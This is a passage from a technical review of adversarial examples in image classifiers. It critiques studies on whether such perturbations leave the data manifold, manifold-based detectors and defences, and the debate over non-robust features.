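As with the letters, the distance from the subspace roughly matched the length of r, and Stutz and colleagues again concluded that the adversarial examples leave the manifold almost orthogonally.

They call the approximation crude. Neighbouring digits can be separated by much more than the length of r, and if the manifold curves over that distance, the differences between digits do not point along it. The choice of 50 also matters. If the manifold has 152 dimensions, the highest credible estimate for MNIST, the subspace misses at least 102 tangent directions, and the method counts movement along them as leaving the manifold.

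However, the subspace contains real variation in handwriting. On-manifold adversarial digits from the generative models were closer to it than ordinary adversarial digits, even though ordinary attacks usually changed the pixels less. This held when the researchers centred the subspace on the average of the neighbours instead of on the original digit. The method can therefore tell a change in handwriting from an ordinary adversarial perturbation, but it is less clear that it can tell such a perturbation from random noise.

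### What a random perturbation would do

A random perturbation has on average 50/784, or 6.4%, of its squared length in the 50-dimensional subspace, so it ends at a distance from the subspace of √(1 − 0.064) = 0.97 times its length. For the six dimensions of a letter, the ratio is 0.996. Random noise would therefore also seem to leave the manifold almost orthogonally, but Stutz and colleagues don't compare their attacks with it.

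Distance is also an insensitive measure of direction, because it depends on the square root of the perpendicular share.

| Share of squared length along the subspace | Distance from the subspace, relative to the length of r |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8% (random, 6 dimensions) | 0.996 |
| 6.4% (random, 50 dimensions) | 0.97 |
| 19% (three times the random share) | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.71 |

A perturbation that favoured the 50 directions three times as strongly as noise does would still end at a distance from the subspace equal to 90% of its length. On a plot of distances, it would be hard to distinguish from a perturbation at right angles to the subspace. Shamir and colleagues' MNIST perturbations had almost four times the tangent share of noise, but their distance from the estimated tangent space was still 96% of their length, compared with 99% for noise.

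The EMNIST result therefore rules out perturbations that run mostly along the estimated manifold, but it doesn't show that the classifier is unusually sensitive to directions off it. Showing that would require reporting the share of r inside the subspace and the same share for random perturbations of equal length.

### The argument from a flat loss

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect adversarial perturbations to be at right angles to the manifold. A well-trained classifier has a loss near zero everywhere on the manifold. If the loss is constant there, its gradient has no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient must leave it.

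The proof requires an exactly constant loss, and a small one isn't enough. With two classes and a score g that is positive for the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓ loss = −(1 − p) ∇ₓ g,

where p is the probability of the correct class. When the classifier is confident, 1 − p is tiny, but it shrinks the tangent and normal parts of the gradient by the same factor. In the earlier linear example with tangent weights of norm 1 and normal weights of norm 3, the tangent share is 10% whether the loss is 0.1 or one-millionth.

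The assumption also conflicts with the existence of on-manifold adversarial examples, since the loss must rise along the manifold on the way to one. The argument could still be roughly right for a typical digit far from any other class, but only if the score itself changes much more slowly along the manifold than off it. The experiment was meant to test whether it does.

### Random starts and the Carlini-Wagner runs

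The attack itself may add to the distance. PGD's random starting displacement is mostly perpendicular to a 50-dimensional subspace, and later steps follow the gradient of the loss, so they wouldn't tend to undo a displacement that doesn't affect the loss. An attack that minimizes the length of the perturbation would remove that displacement.

How much this matters depends on how Stutz and colleagues measure the size of the random start, which their description leaves open. They draw a random Gaussian direction and scale it to a random size below the limit. If they measure that size by the largest pixel change, the start has an average L2 length of about 1.2 before the pixel limits shorten it, and the distances in their EMNIST plots also run up to about 1.2. If they use the L2 norm, as in the formula they print for their L2 attack, the average is only 0.15. The steps that follow add a smaller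 distortion of the same kind because they use Adam, whose first step changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount, however little that pixel matters to the classifier.

The supplement includes runs of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, which could have avoided these problems. The adversarial examples were again clearly off the manifold on both FONTS and EMNIST, so the effect doesn't require an L-infinity limit. But the plots show only distances from the manifold, not the length of the perturbations or how far from the manifold random perturbations of the same length would have landed.

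These runs also didn't search for the shortest perturbation. Stutz and colleagues fixed the weight of the length penalty at 1 and required a wrong digit's score to exceed the right digit's by 1.5. In the two-class example with a margin of 2 and weights of norm 4, this requirement gives a perturbation of length 3.5/4 = 0.875, although 0.5 is enough to reach the boundary. The extra length can change the perturbation's direction in a network, though not in a linear classifier. The runs confirm that ordinary L2 attacks leave the manifold, but don't show whether they do so more than noise would.

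### Attacking through a decoder

To find on-manifold adversarial examples, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model, a VAE-GAN, for each digit. Each model has an encoder that compresses an image to 10 latent coordinates and a decoder that generates an image from them. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish decoded images from real ones, while the decoder learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Training also pushes the latent coordinates toward a standard normal distribution.

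The attack encodes a digit as z = enc(x), then looks for a change ζ to the latent coordinates that solves

maximise loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) subject to |ζᵢ| ≤ 0.3 for every coordinate.

The latent-space attack uses the same optimiser as the pixel attack and backpropagates through both the classifier and the decoder. It keeps every latent coordinate between −2 and 2, the range that contains most of the decoder's training inputs. The attacker can't add arbitrary speckle, because the decoder generates every image the classifier receives.

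The successful changes look like handwriting, and one removed the tail of an 8. On FONTS, where the attack can use the true drawing program, it shifted, sheared, scaled or rotated the letter. Stutz and colleagues found such examples "significantly harder to obtain" than ordinary ones.

The researchers also attacked the same FONTS letters through a learned decoder, a VAE-GAN, which showed what such a decoder gets wrong. These attacks tended to change a letter's boldness or small details instead of its position and angle, and the decoder sometimes drew irregular shapes that no font contains. Some of the "on-manifold" digits from EMNIST have presumably left the manifold in the same way. The number of on-manifold errors would be too high if flaws in the drawing cause the classifier to misclassify digits, or too low if the decoder can't produce the unusual handwriting that the classifier gets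 wrong.

The assumption that each model produces only its own class can also fail. The letters in FONTS can rotate by up to 90 degrees, and an H on its side looks much like an I with wide serifs. When Stutz and colleagues trained one VAE-GAN on all the digits, they lowered the latent limit to 0.1 to preserve the labels, but some digits still changed class.

### Fewer errors on the manifold as accuracy improves

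Stutz and colleagues trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images. On FONTS and EMNIST, the networks with lower test error also resisted the latent attack better. The relationship was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated clothes looked less like the real images that networks misclassify. The researchers conclude that robustness on the manifold is "essentially generalization", because an on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set. The experiments on synthetic data also support this conclusion.

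The ordinary attack's success rate barely changed with training set size, and against fully connected networks it stayed near 100% whatever the test error. The off-manifold view predicts this, because more handwriting gives a network no information about images that aren't handwriting. But an attack that nearly always succeeds can't show a modest gain in robustness. A perturbation limit below 0.3, or the average length of the shortest successful perturbation, would have been a better test.

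On-manifold adversarial examples are much more common when the attacker may make larger changes. In the EMNIST plots, an attack with an L2 limit of 0.3 on the latent change succeeded on at most about 3% of digits. A latent version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which penalises the change but sets no limit on it, succeeded on roughly half or more. The networks therefore classified reliably only close to the starting digit, at least on the manifold that the decoder had learned.

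Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on the latent adversarial examples. This lowered the test error on FONTS, especially when there were few training images, and to a lesser extent on EMNIST, but it did not protect against ordinary attacks. Training on ordinary adversarial examples did protect against them, but it required about 1.5 to 2 times as many FONTS images to reach the same accuracy. Training on examples from the single model for all digits slightly increased the test error, probably because some of them had the wrong label.

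### Higher success rates along the manifold

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that approximate on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. This seems to contradict the account above.

Their latent attack on MNIST also uses a decoder with 10 latent coordinates. The decoder belongs to a conditional variational autoencoder, a single model that takes the digit's label as an extra input. They allowed a latent change of up to 1 and compared this attack with pixel attacks under an L-infinity limit of 0.3. The table shows accuracy on test digits after the attacks.

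| Training | No attack | Pixels, one step | Pixels, PGD | Latent, one step | Latent, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 98.82% | 47.38% | 3.92% | 42.37% | 10.74% |
| On pixel PGD | 98.73% | 96.50% | 95.51% | 52.17% | 15.53% |
| On latent PGD | 98.63% | 20.63% | 2.11% | 99.66% | 96.78% |
| On both | 98.45% | 97.31% | 95.70% | 99.27% | 96.03% |

With the stronger form of each attack, pixel PGD reduced the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 3.92% and latent PGD reduced it to 10.74%, which contradicts the headline claim. The claim holds for the network trained on pixel PGD, but that network had been trained to resist only the pixel attack. The network trained on latent PGD shows the reverse pattern.

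The training results are better evidence than the comparison of success rates. Training against one attack protects the network from that attack but leaves it open to the other. If both attacks exploited the same weakness, some of the protection should carry over. A network trained against both resisted each almost as well as a network trained against that attack alone, and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images. Stutz and colleagues likewise found that latent training didn't help against pixel attacks.

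In the table, the network was right on 99.66% of digits under the one-step latent attack after latent training, but on only 98.63% of real test digits, which is a reason for caution about the decoded digits. They must be easier in some respect, even after an attack. The decoder may smooth away unusual handwriting, or it may leave traces of its input label that the network could learn to recognise. Xiao and colleagues don't report accuracy on digits decoded without an attack, which would show how much of the effect comes from decoding alone.

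### Attacks of equal length on photographs

As with Squiggles, the latent and pixel limits are in different units, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a decoded image can be far from the original. They therefore ran a second experiment, on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, with the same L2 pixel limit for both attacks. One attack could change an image only along the directions in which its class varies most, and the other only along those in which the class varies least.

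With 500 directions each, the high-variance attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 12% and the low-variance attack reduced it to 22%. An unrestricted attack reduced it to 5.27%. High-variance perturbations were more damaging than low-variance ones of equal length, which counts against the idea, from the boundary tilting theory, that networks are weakest where the data vary least.

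But many of the 500 high-variance directions may be normal to the manifold at any given photograph. An attack on 500 randomly chosen directions would have provided a baseline here too.

The figures for the adversarially trained network are harder to use. An unrestricted attack left accuracy at 73.22%, while the attacks restricted to 1,000 directions left it at 58.74% and 66.43%. A restricted attack can't do more damage than the best unrestricted one under the same limit, so either the limits were different or the unrestricted search was poor. Xiao and colleagues also report the lower accuracy for the low-variance attack but conclude the opposite, so they may have swapped the labels.

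### Whether the two studies conflict

Stutz and colleagues study where an unrestricted attack ends up, while Xiao and colleagues study how much damage an attack can do when confined to part of the space. A network's nearest errors can lie off the manifold even if it has many others farther away along it.

Much of the apparent disagreement over how common on-manifold errors are comes from differences in the latent limit. If latent coordinates follow a standard normal distribution, two unrelated drawings of the same digit typically differ by √2 = 1.41 in each coordinate. The limit of 0.3 is about a fifth of that difference. If Xiao and colleagues also apply their limit of 1 to each coordinate separately, it is about 70% of the difference, and their attacker can almost replace one person's 4 with another's. Stutz and colleagues' attacks also succeeded much more often when run without a fixed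 limit.

Xiao and colleagues' theory is consistent with Stutz and colleagues' findings about the direction of ordinary attacks. They model two classes as Gaussian clouds in a subspace of pixel space and show that an unrestricted attack raises the loss without bound by leaving the subspace. But their loss, the negative log-likelihood, measures how improbable an image is for its class. An image off the subspace has zero probability, so its loss is infinite whether or not the classifier mislabels it, and the theorem therefore can't show where a classifier's errors lie.

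They also compared how much MNIST digits vary in each principal direction before and after an attack. Pixel attacks on a network trained against pixel attacks added variance mainly in directions where digits normally vary little. Latent attacks on a network trained against latent attacks added variance in the ten directions where digits vary most. The latent result is informative because most kinds of noise wouldn't be concentrated in those ten directions. The pixel result has the same weakness as the EMNIST measurement, since random noise adds equal variance in every direction and is also most noticeable where there was almost no variance before.

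Neither study reports a comparison in a common unit. For each digit, such a comparison would divide the L2 length of the shortest perturbation that stays on the estimated manifold by the L2 length of the shortest perturbation overall. In the linear example with normal weights of norm 3, this ratio was 3.16.

### Other searches along a learned manifold

Not every attack that uses a learned manifold produces on-manifold images. Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *ManiGen*, describe an attack that needs only the classifier's final answers, not its gradients. It relies on an autoencoder AE and looks for a perturbation r that solves

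minimise ‖r‖₂ − c ‖AE(x + r) − AE(x)‖₂

while keeping the pixels in range. The image should change very little, while the autoencoder's reconstruction of it changes a lot. They assume that such an image will also fool a classifier, and report a success rate of 100% against undefended networks.

The classifier receives x + r, not the autoencoder's reconstruction, and nothing keeps x + r on the manifold, so the method's success isn't evidence that the classifier makes errors there. Although they describe the method as a search along the manifold, it is closer to an attack on the autoencoder whose perturbations transfer to the classifier.

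Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, avoid the decoder and estimate the manifold directly from distances between images. Each round of their attack has four steps:

1. Compute the classifier's gradient at the current image.
2. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies in the estimated tangent plane.
3. Move the image along that part.
4. Project the result back to the curved manifold.

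They tested it on computer-generated pictures of seven types of vehicle, not on digits. The viewing angle for each vehicle has two coordinates, so they used a two-dimensional tangent plane. One attack started from a pickup truck seen from 30 degrees above the horizontal and found an error at 39 degrees. The network had been trained only on angles from 10 to 30 degrees, so this was an ordinary failure to generalise. Another attack, within the training range, led to images of an SUV with a reflection on its side, a rare feature that often made the network classify the SUV as a box truck.

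The researchers needed enormous step sizes because the tangent part of the gradient was "several orders of magnitude" smaller than the whole. Like the right angles on EMNIST, this result has to be compared with what a random vector would give. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 dimensions, so a random vector's projection onto a plane typically has about 1/157 of the vector's length. Chance alone would therefore produce a reduction of about two orders of magnitude, and only a larger one would show that the network was less sensitive to the viewing angle than to a typical direction in pixel space.

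## Detectors and generative defences as tests of the off-manifold view

If a classifier mislabels adversarial digits because they lie off the data manifold, a good model of real digits should be able to detect them or move them back to where the classifier is accurate. Researchers have built many detectors and defences on this idea, and others have tried to break them.

The earlier linear example, with tangent weights of norm 1 and normal weights of norm 3, shows how much such a defence should help. Projecting the attacked image onto the surface removes the normal part of the perturbation, so the score rises from 0 to 1.8 and the label is right again. An attacker who knows about the projection has to work along the surface, where the perturbation needed to fool this classifier is 3.16 times as long. Even a perfect projection would make no difference to a classifier with no normal weights.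 A useful measure of the defence is therefore how much longer the perturbation has to be once the attacker takes the defence into account.

### Density among the network's features

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that adversarial examples are off the manifold and ask where they could be. A 7 that the network labels 1 might be far from all real 1s, or it might be close to them and to the decision boundary. They expected the hardest case to be a 7 that is close to the 1s but far from the boundary. To catch digits that are far from the class the network assigns, they measure a kernel density:

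K(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training images of the digit that the network outputs, φ(x) is the network's last hidden layer activations for x, and σ is a bandwidth. Biggio and colleagues used a similar density term but compared pixels rather than activations. For digits near the boundary, Feinman and colleagues also measure how much the network's output varies over repeated runs with dropout.

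They tested both measures on a convolutional MNIST network with 98.7% accuracy, and compared each adversarial digit with the original and with a copy that carried random noise of about the same size. Depending on the attack, the adversarial digit's density was lower than the original's in 90.5% to 98.5% of cases, and lower than the noisy copy's in 86.7% to 98.7%. The EMNIST distance measurements lacked this comparison with noise. A detector that combined density and dropout had an AUC of 92.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial digit as more suspicious than a random normal or noisy one.

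But φ comes from the classifier under attack. An attack moves a digit's features from one cluster towards another, and density is low between clusters whether or not the image is on the manifold. Feinman and colleagues followed an iterative attack step by step and saw the density among the true class fall as the density among the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed near the point where the label changed. Real digits that the network misclassifies may also have low density. If so, the detector responds to errors in general, and its success is weak evidence about whether adversarial images lie off the manifold.

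### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows around an image. If F(t) is the share of images within a distance t, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

LID = lim (t → 0) t F′(t) / F(t).

For data spread evenly over a d-dimensional sheet, the ratio is d, so this is a dimension estimate like that of Pope and colleagues, but for a single image. With a finite sample, they estimate it from the distances t₁ to t_k to the k nearest neighbours:

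LID ≈ −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(tᵢ / t_k)]⁻¹.

They expect a higher value off the manifold, partly because an attacked image's neighbours are likely to come from more than one class. A simpler reason is that moving the image at right angles to the sheet containing its neighbours makes their distances more nearly equal, which raises the estimate. For example, neighbours at distances of 5, 6, 7 and 8 give an estimate of 4.5. A move of 5 units adds 25 to every squared distance, so the distances become 7.1, 7.8, 8.6 and 9.4, and the estimate rises to 7.0.

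A perpendicular move of 1.62, the length of a typical L-BFGS perturbation, would raise the estimate only to 4.8. Pixel distances are therefore poorly suited to detecting the effect when neighbours are this far apart. Ma and colleagues compute LID from the activations of every layer and train a logistic regression on the results. On CIFAR-10, single-layer scores began to separate adversarial images from the others only in the fully connected layers near the output, so this detector, too, depends mostly on how the classifier represents the image.

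On MNIST they used the 20 nearest neighbours within random batches of 100 images. The table shows the AUC for each detector, in percent.

| Attack | Kernel density | Density and dropout | LID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient | 78.1 | 82.4 | 96.9 |
| Iterative, stopped at the first error | 98.1 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| Iterative, fixed number of steps | 98.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| Saliency map (changes pixels in pairs) | 68.8 | 90.1 | 92.2 |
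| Carlini-Wagner | 95.2 | 95.4 | 99.2 |

Noisy digits counted as non-adversarial, so LID does more than detect changed pixels. But Ma and colleagues discarded every test digit that the network misclassified without an attack, so they didn't compare adversarial digits with ordinary errors. All these detectors also learned from labelled adversarial digits, although the off-manifold view implies that a model of real digits should be enough to detect them.

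### Distance from a learned manifold, and likelihood

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Data Manifolds*, Jha, Jang and colleagues estimate a low-dimensional manifold using only ordinary training images, without labels, and treat a large distance from it as a sign of attack. They found that adversarial examples were farther from the manifold than real images, and that the distance grew with the attack's confidence. They conclude that the examples most likely to cause an error are also easier to detect.

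The increase in distance from the manifold with attack confidence is weaker evidence for the off-manifold view than it seems. An attacker can raise the confidence by lengthening the perturbation, and doubling its length in the same direction also doubles its component normal to the manifold, however small that component is. Stronger random noise also moves a digit farther from the manifold. The distance divided by the perturbation's length would be more informative.

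Confident errors can be harder to detect than errors near the decision boundary. On MNIST, the combined detector of Feinman and colleagues had an AUC of 97.2% when an iterative attack stopped at the boundary, but 82.1% when the attack continued well past it. Dropout no longer helped much in the second case because the network's wrong answers had become more stable.

*PixelDefend* (2017) replaces distance with likelihood. It uses a network that estimates the probability of each pixel from the pixels before it, so that an image's probability is

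p(x) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Grey speckle on a black background contains many improbable pixels, which lower the product of the pixel probabilities. The defence then changes the image slightly to make it more probable and gives the result to the classifier.

An image can have a high likelihood without resembling real data. The point of highest density can be far from almost every sample, as with the noisy copies of the Squiggles curves. A plain or blurred image can be more probable under the model than a real digit, so a detector that flags only low likelihoods would miss that image.

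### Mapping a digit back

MagNet, which Meng and Chen proposed in 2017, uses autoencoders trained on real images. It rejects images that they reconstruct poorly and classifies the reconstructions of the rest. If an autoencoder can output only digits, its reconstruction should not contain the speckle that an attack adds.

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), uses a generator G that draws images from latent coordinates z. For each input x, it searches for the coordinates that

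minimise ‖G(z) − x‖²,

and the classifier receives G(z). Whatever the attacker did to the pixels, the classifier only ever receives an image that the generator can draw. This protects the label if the search returns the right digit and if the classifier is right about everything the generator draws near it.

Schott and colleagues (2018) trained one variational autoencoder for each digit instead of using a separate classifier. To classify an image, their method searches for the best explanation of it under each model and chooses the digit whose model makes the image most likely. They reported that most perturbations that fooled this classifier moved the image towards one that a person would also find ambiguous.

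A simplified version, which picks the digit whose manifold is nearest, shows why this can work. Let D be the distance from the original image to the nearest manifold of another digit, and δ the distance to its own. A perturbation r can increase the second distance to at most δ + ‖r‖ and reduce the first to no less than D − ‖r‖. The label is therefore safe, in every direction, if

‖r‖ < (D − δ)/2.

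The smallest gap that Risse and colleagues found between digits of different classes is 3.03. With this value of D, the safe length is 1.5 if the models are perfect (δ = 0), but only 0.47 if δ is 2.1, the average error of Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder. Most digits have a larger D, but a poor model of the manifold shortens their safe length too.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors and evaded all of them. Without a detector, the average perturbation on MNIST had an L2 norm of 2.05. The table shows how well five of the detectors worked on MNIST against an attack that didn't account for them, and how large the perturbations became when the attack was designed to evade them.

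| Method | Attack ignores it | Average L2 norm when the attack accounts for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An extra class for adversarial digits | Detects 98.5% | 2.26 |
| A separate detector network | Detects 98% | 2.31 |
| Kernel density | Detects them, no rate given | 3.81 |
| Dropout | Detects 75% | 3.68 |
| Blurring each 3 by 3 region | Corrects 80% | No increase |

Kernel density, the most effective of the five, forced the attacker to make the perturbation 1.86 times as long, with a length of 3.81. People begin to notice changes of that length, which is also more than the smallest gap between digits of different classes. On CIFAR-10, kernel density failed even against an attacker who didn't know about it, because 80% of adversarial photographs had a higher density than their originals.

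The 1.86 doesn't measure how much larger a perturbation must be to stay on the manifold. An image can have ordinary features in the last hidden layer and still have speckle in its background, so restricting the attacker to real handwriting might require larger perturbations. On the other hand, a better search might have found smaller ones.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine more methods. Seven seemed robust because their gradients were useless to an attacker, although misclassified inputs still existed close to the originals. Under attacks designed to work around this, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5% with LID and 9% with *PixelDefend*. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The perturbation limit in that test was 0.005 after division by the number of pixels, which probably means an L2 norm of 0.005 × 784 = 3.9.

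That study included no attack on LID for digits. Ma and colleagues had tried one, and it failed on all 1,000 MNIST images. But their attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it could in principle have turned each digit into a real digit of another class, which the classifier would label as that class and the detector would usually accept. Its failure on every image therefore suggests that the search was poor, and Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the signs of misleading gradients.

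MagNet did no better: Carlini and Wagner evaded it too, in separate work on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Border pixels and principal components

One of the ten detectors shows that an adversarial digit can leave the manifold even when the attack doesn't require it. The detector checked for unusual values in the last principal components, the directions in which images vary least, and it worked on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner found that the last 74 components held less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance and consisted mostly of border pixels, which are black in almost every digit. The detector worked because the attack had turned some of these pixels slightly grey.

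This does depart from the data, since no pen stroke reaches those pixels. But the errors didn't depend on it. Attacks that changed only the leading components also succeeded, and the detector didn't flag them. On CIFAR-10, where the borders contain ordinary image content, adversarial and real images didn't differ in this way.

The same study tested a defence that keeps only the leading components. A fully connected network that received 25 components was nearly three times as hard to fool as one that received all 784. In the linear example, a factor of three would mean that only a ninth of the original perturbation's squared length lay in the retained directions. This agrees with the view that such networks are vulnerable mainly in directions along which digits hardly vary.

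Convolutional networks gave a different result. Carlini and Wagner projected each digit onto its leading components, turned it back into an image and trained a convolutional network on the results. This network was no more robust than an unprotected one, which was already more robust than the fully connected network with 25 components. Low-variance directions therefore seem to matter much less to a convolutional network on MNIST. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of normal directions, because a curved manifold of, say, 13 dimensions leaves at least 12 normal directions at each digit within a flat space of 25 dimensions.

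### Errors on the manifold or a poor copy of it

An image can evade a detector without being close to real handwriting, so these failures don't establish that adversarial examples need not be off the manifold, though they are often taken as evidence for it. Defense-GAN is a better test because its classifier receives only images from the generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits on the generator's own manifold. A perfect projection would leave these digits unchanged, and accuracy would fall to 0%. In practice, the defence kept 55% accuracy because its imperfect search for a matching generated image disturbed the attacker's images.

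Kindermans and Staats reply that such defences failed because a good manifold is hard to learn in practice. The generator's manifold differs from that of real digits. Like Stutz and colleagues' learned decoder for letters, the generator may produce shapes that the real data don't contain, such as strokes that break off in odd places, and a classifier trained on real handwriting can't be expected to classify those correctly.

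The disagreement can be settled on synthetic data but not on MNIST, because nobody has MNIST's true manifold to compare with the copy. On Squiggles, the latent attack did far less damage than the pixel attack, so a defence with a perfect copy of the manifold could have stopped most of the damage, which supports Kindermans and Staats. On the concentric spheres, even a perfect copy could be useless, because the network's errors were on the sphere itself.

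The answer therefore depends on how well the classifier has learned the manifold. On MNIST, which has far fewer training images than Squiggles, both explanations probably contribute. A direct test would be to run a defence like Defense-GAN on Stutz and colleagues' letters twice, once with a learned generator and once with the program that draws them. If only the version using the drawing program resisted an informed attacker, the other version's failure would be due to errors in the learned copy of the manifold. If neither version resisted, the classifier's errors would lie on the manifold.

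A better density model would help detectors catch adversarial digits that are off the manifold, but it would probably accept those that are on it.

### Newer detectors and diffusion models

In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) focus on models that process images and text together, such as CLIP, rather than on digit classifiers. They apply LID, kernel density and two other distance measures to these models. They argue that attacks push an image's embedding, the model's numerical representation of it, off the manifold of normal embeddings, and so farther from a randomly chosen normal one. They report consistently high AUCs, including under attacks that took the detector into account.

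Their distance argument doesn't by itself identify points off a manifold. If normal embeddings have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the expected squared distance from a point z to a random one of them is

‖z − μ‖² + tr Σ,

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. Only the first term depends on z, so the score rises with distance from the average. An unusual but genuine photograph would raise it too.

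Diffusion models offer another way to map images back to the manifold. In *DiffPure* (2022), Nie and colleagues add noise to an image and use a diffusion model to remove it, hoping to remove the perturbation as well. They tested this on photographs, not digits. Near the manifold, a diffusion model's corrections point along normal directions, so this kind of purifier should remove the normal part of a perturbation and leave most of the tangent part.

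Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel makes parts of an MNIST digit hard to read, but the noise also has a standard deviation of only 0.5 along the direction of an adversarial perturbation. A perturbation of length 1.62 still shifts the image by more than three standard deviations in that direction, so removing it depends on the diffusion model's corrections.

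## Training experiments on whether perturbations carry features of the data

Training experiments test what an adversarial perturbation contains, whereas detectors test where the adversarial image lies. Researchers train a new network on altered images and see whether it learns anything about ordinary ones. If a perturbation only exploited a blind spot in one network, the new network would have nothing to learn from it.

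*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) found that networks can learn a lot from adversarial perturbations. The paper argues that datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. Networks use these patterns because training rewards anything predictive, and attacks reverse them.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. For example, if y f(x) averages 0.5 and the attacker can lower it by 0.8 on every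 image, the average becomes −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong class on average.

### Learning from images with wrong labels

The main experiment used photographs, not digits:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target label for each training image, and perturb the image slightly until the network outputs that label.
3. Label the altered image with the target. A picture that people still see as a dog may now have the label "cat".
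4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always replacing one class with the next. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups photographs into a few broad classes.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
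| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target labels fixed by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where a fixed rule assigned the wrong labels. The visible content of a training image therefore predicted its wrong label perfectly, so a network that learned only from what people see would get almost every test image wrong. The new network was still right far more often than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10.

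The same idea could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses these features should fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images and found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

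They also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They altered images until an adversarially trained network represented them like chosen training images, then trained an ordinary network on the results, which was partly robust. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. Under an L-infinity limit of 3/255, the new network kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

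### Other explanations for the result

A perturbation can also contain a faint trace of something visible. If the target labels are random, visible features start out unrelated to them, so even a slight push towards the target creates a correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with ten linear features that small perturbations can't reverse. A classifier that used only these features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label images, but 6.81% after training on the fixed-rule ones. Leakage therefore explains part of the 63.3% and probably none of the 43.7%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet result.)

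*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argues that the perturbations aren't needed. Wallace trained a convolutional network on MNIST to 99.1% accuracy and used it to label pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, so that a dress might get the label 8. A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly. Wallace concludes that this experiment and the one with perturbations are both forms of distillation, in which a new network learns to copy an old one from its answers.

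Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that copying works only if the old network relies on features that are useful for real images. This is right, but the clothing images show that the training images don't need to contain those features in any ordinary sense, since a picture of a dress is not to any degree a picture of an 8. The experiment with altered photographs therefore shows that perturbations carry information about how the old network classifies and that this information is also useful on real images, but it doesn't show that the same patterns occur in real images.

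Shamir and colleagues give a purely geometric explanation. Suppose the original network's boundary passes a distance s below the images of cats and s above those of the other class. An attack moves each cat down by 2s, and the new network learns to give the lowered image the other label. If the new network's boundary passes s above the lowered image, the original cat lies above that boundary, on the cat side. The new network therefore classifies unaltered cats correctly, even though the unaltered images of both classes are at the same height.

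If the perturbation reverses a real feature, as Ilyas and colleagues propose, unaltered images of the two classes should already differ slightly along the direction of the perturbation, whereas under the geometric account they need not differ.

### Perturbations that carry no features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that teach a new network almost nothing about the true classes. His attack lowers the sum of two losses:

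loss of f on the target label + average loss of ten other networks on the true label.

The perturbation has to fool the network f while the other networks still classify the image correctly, so the attack avoids patterns that all the networks use. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10. In the table, "shifted label" means the label that the rule assigns to an image's true class. A network that learned only from the visible content should output this label.

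| Attack | Fools a newly trained network | New network outputs true label | New network outputs shifted label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, L-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

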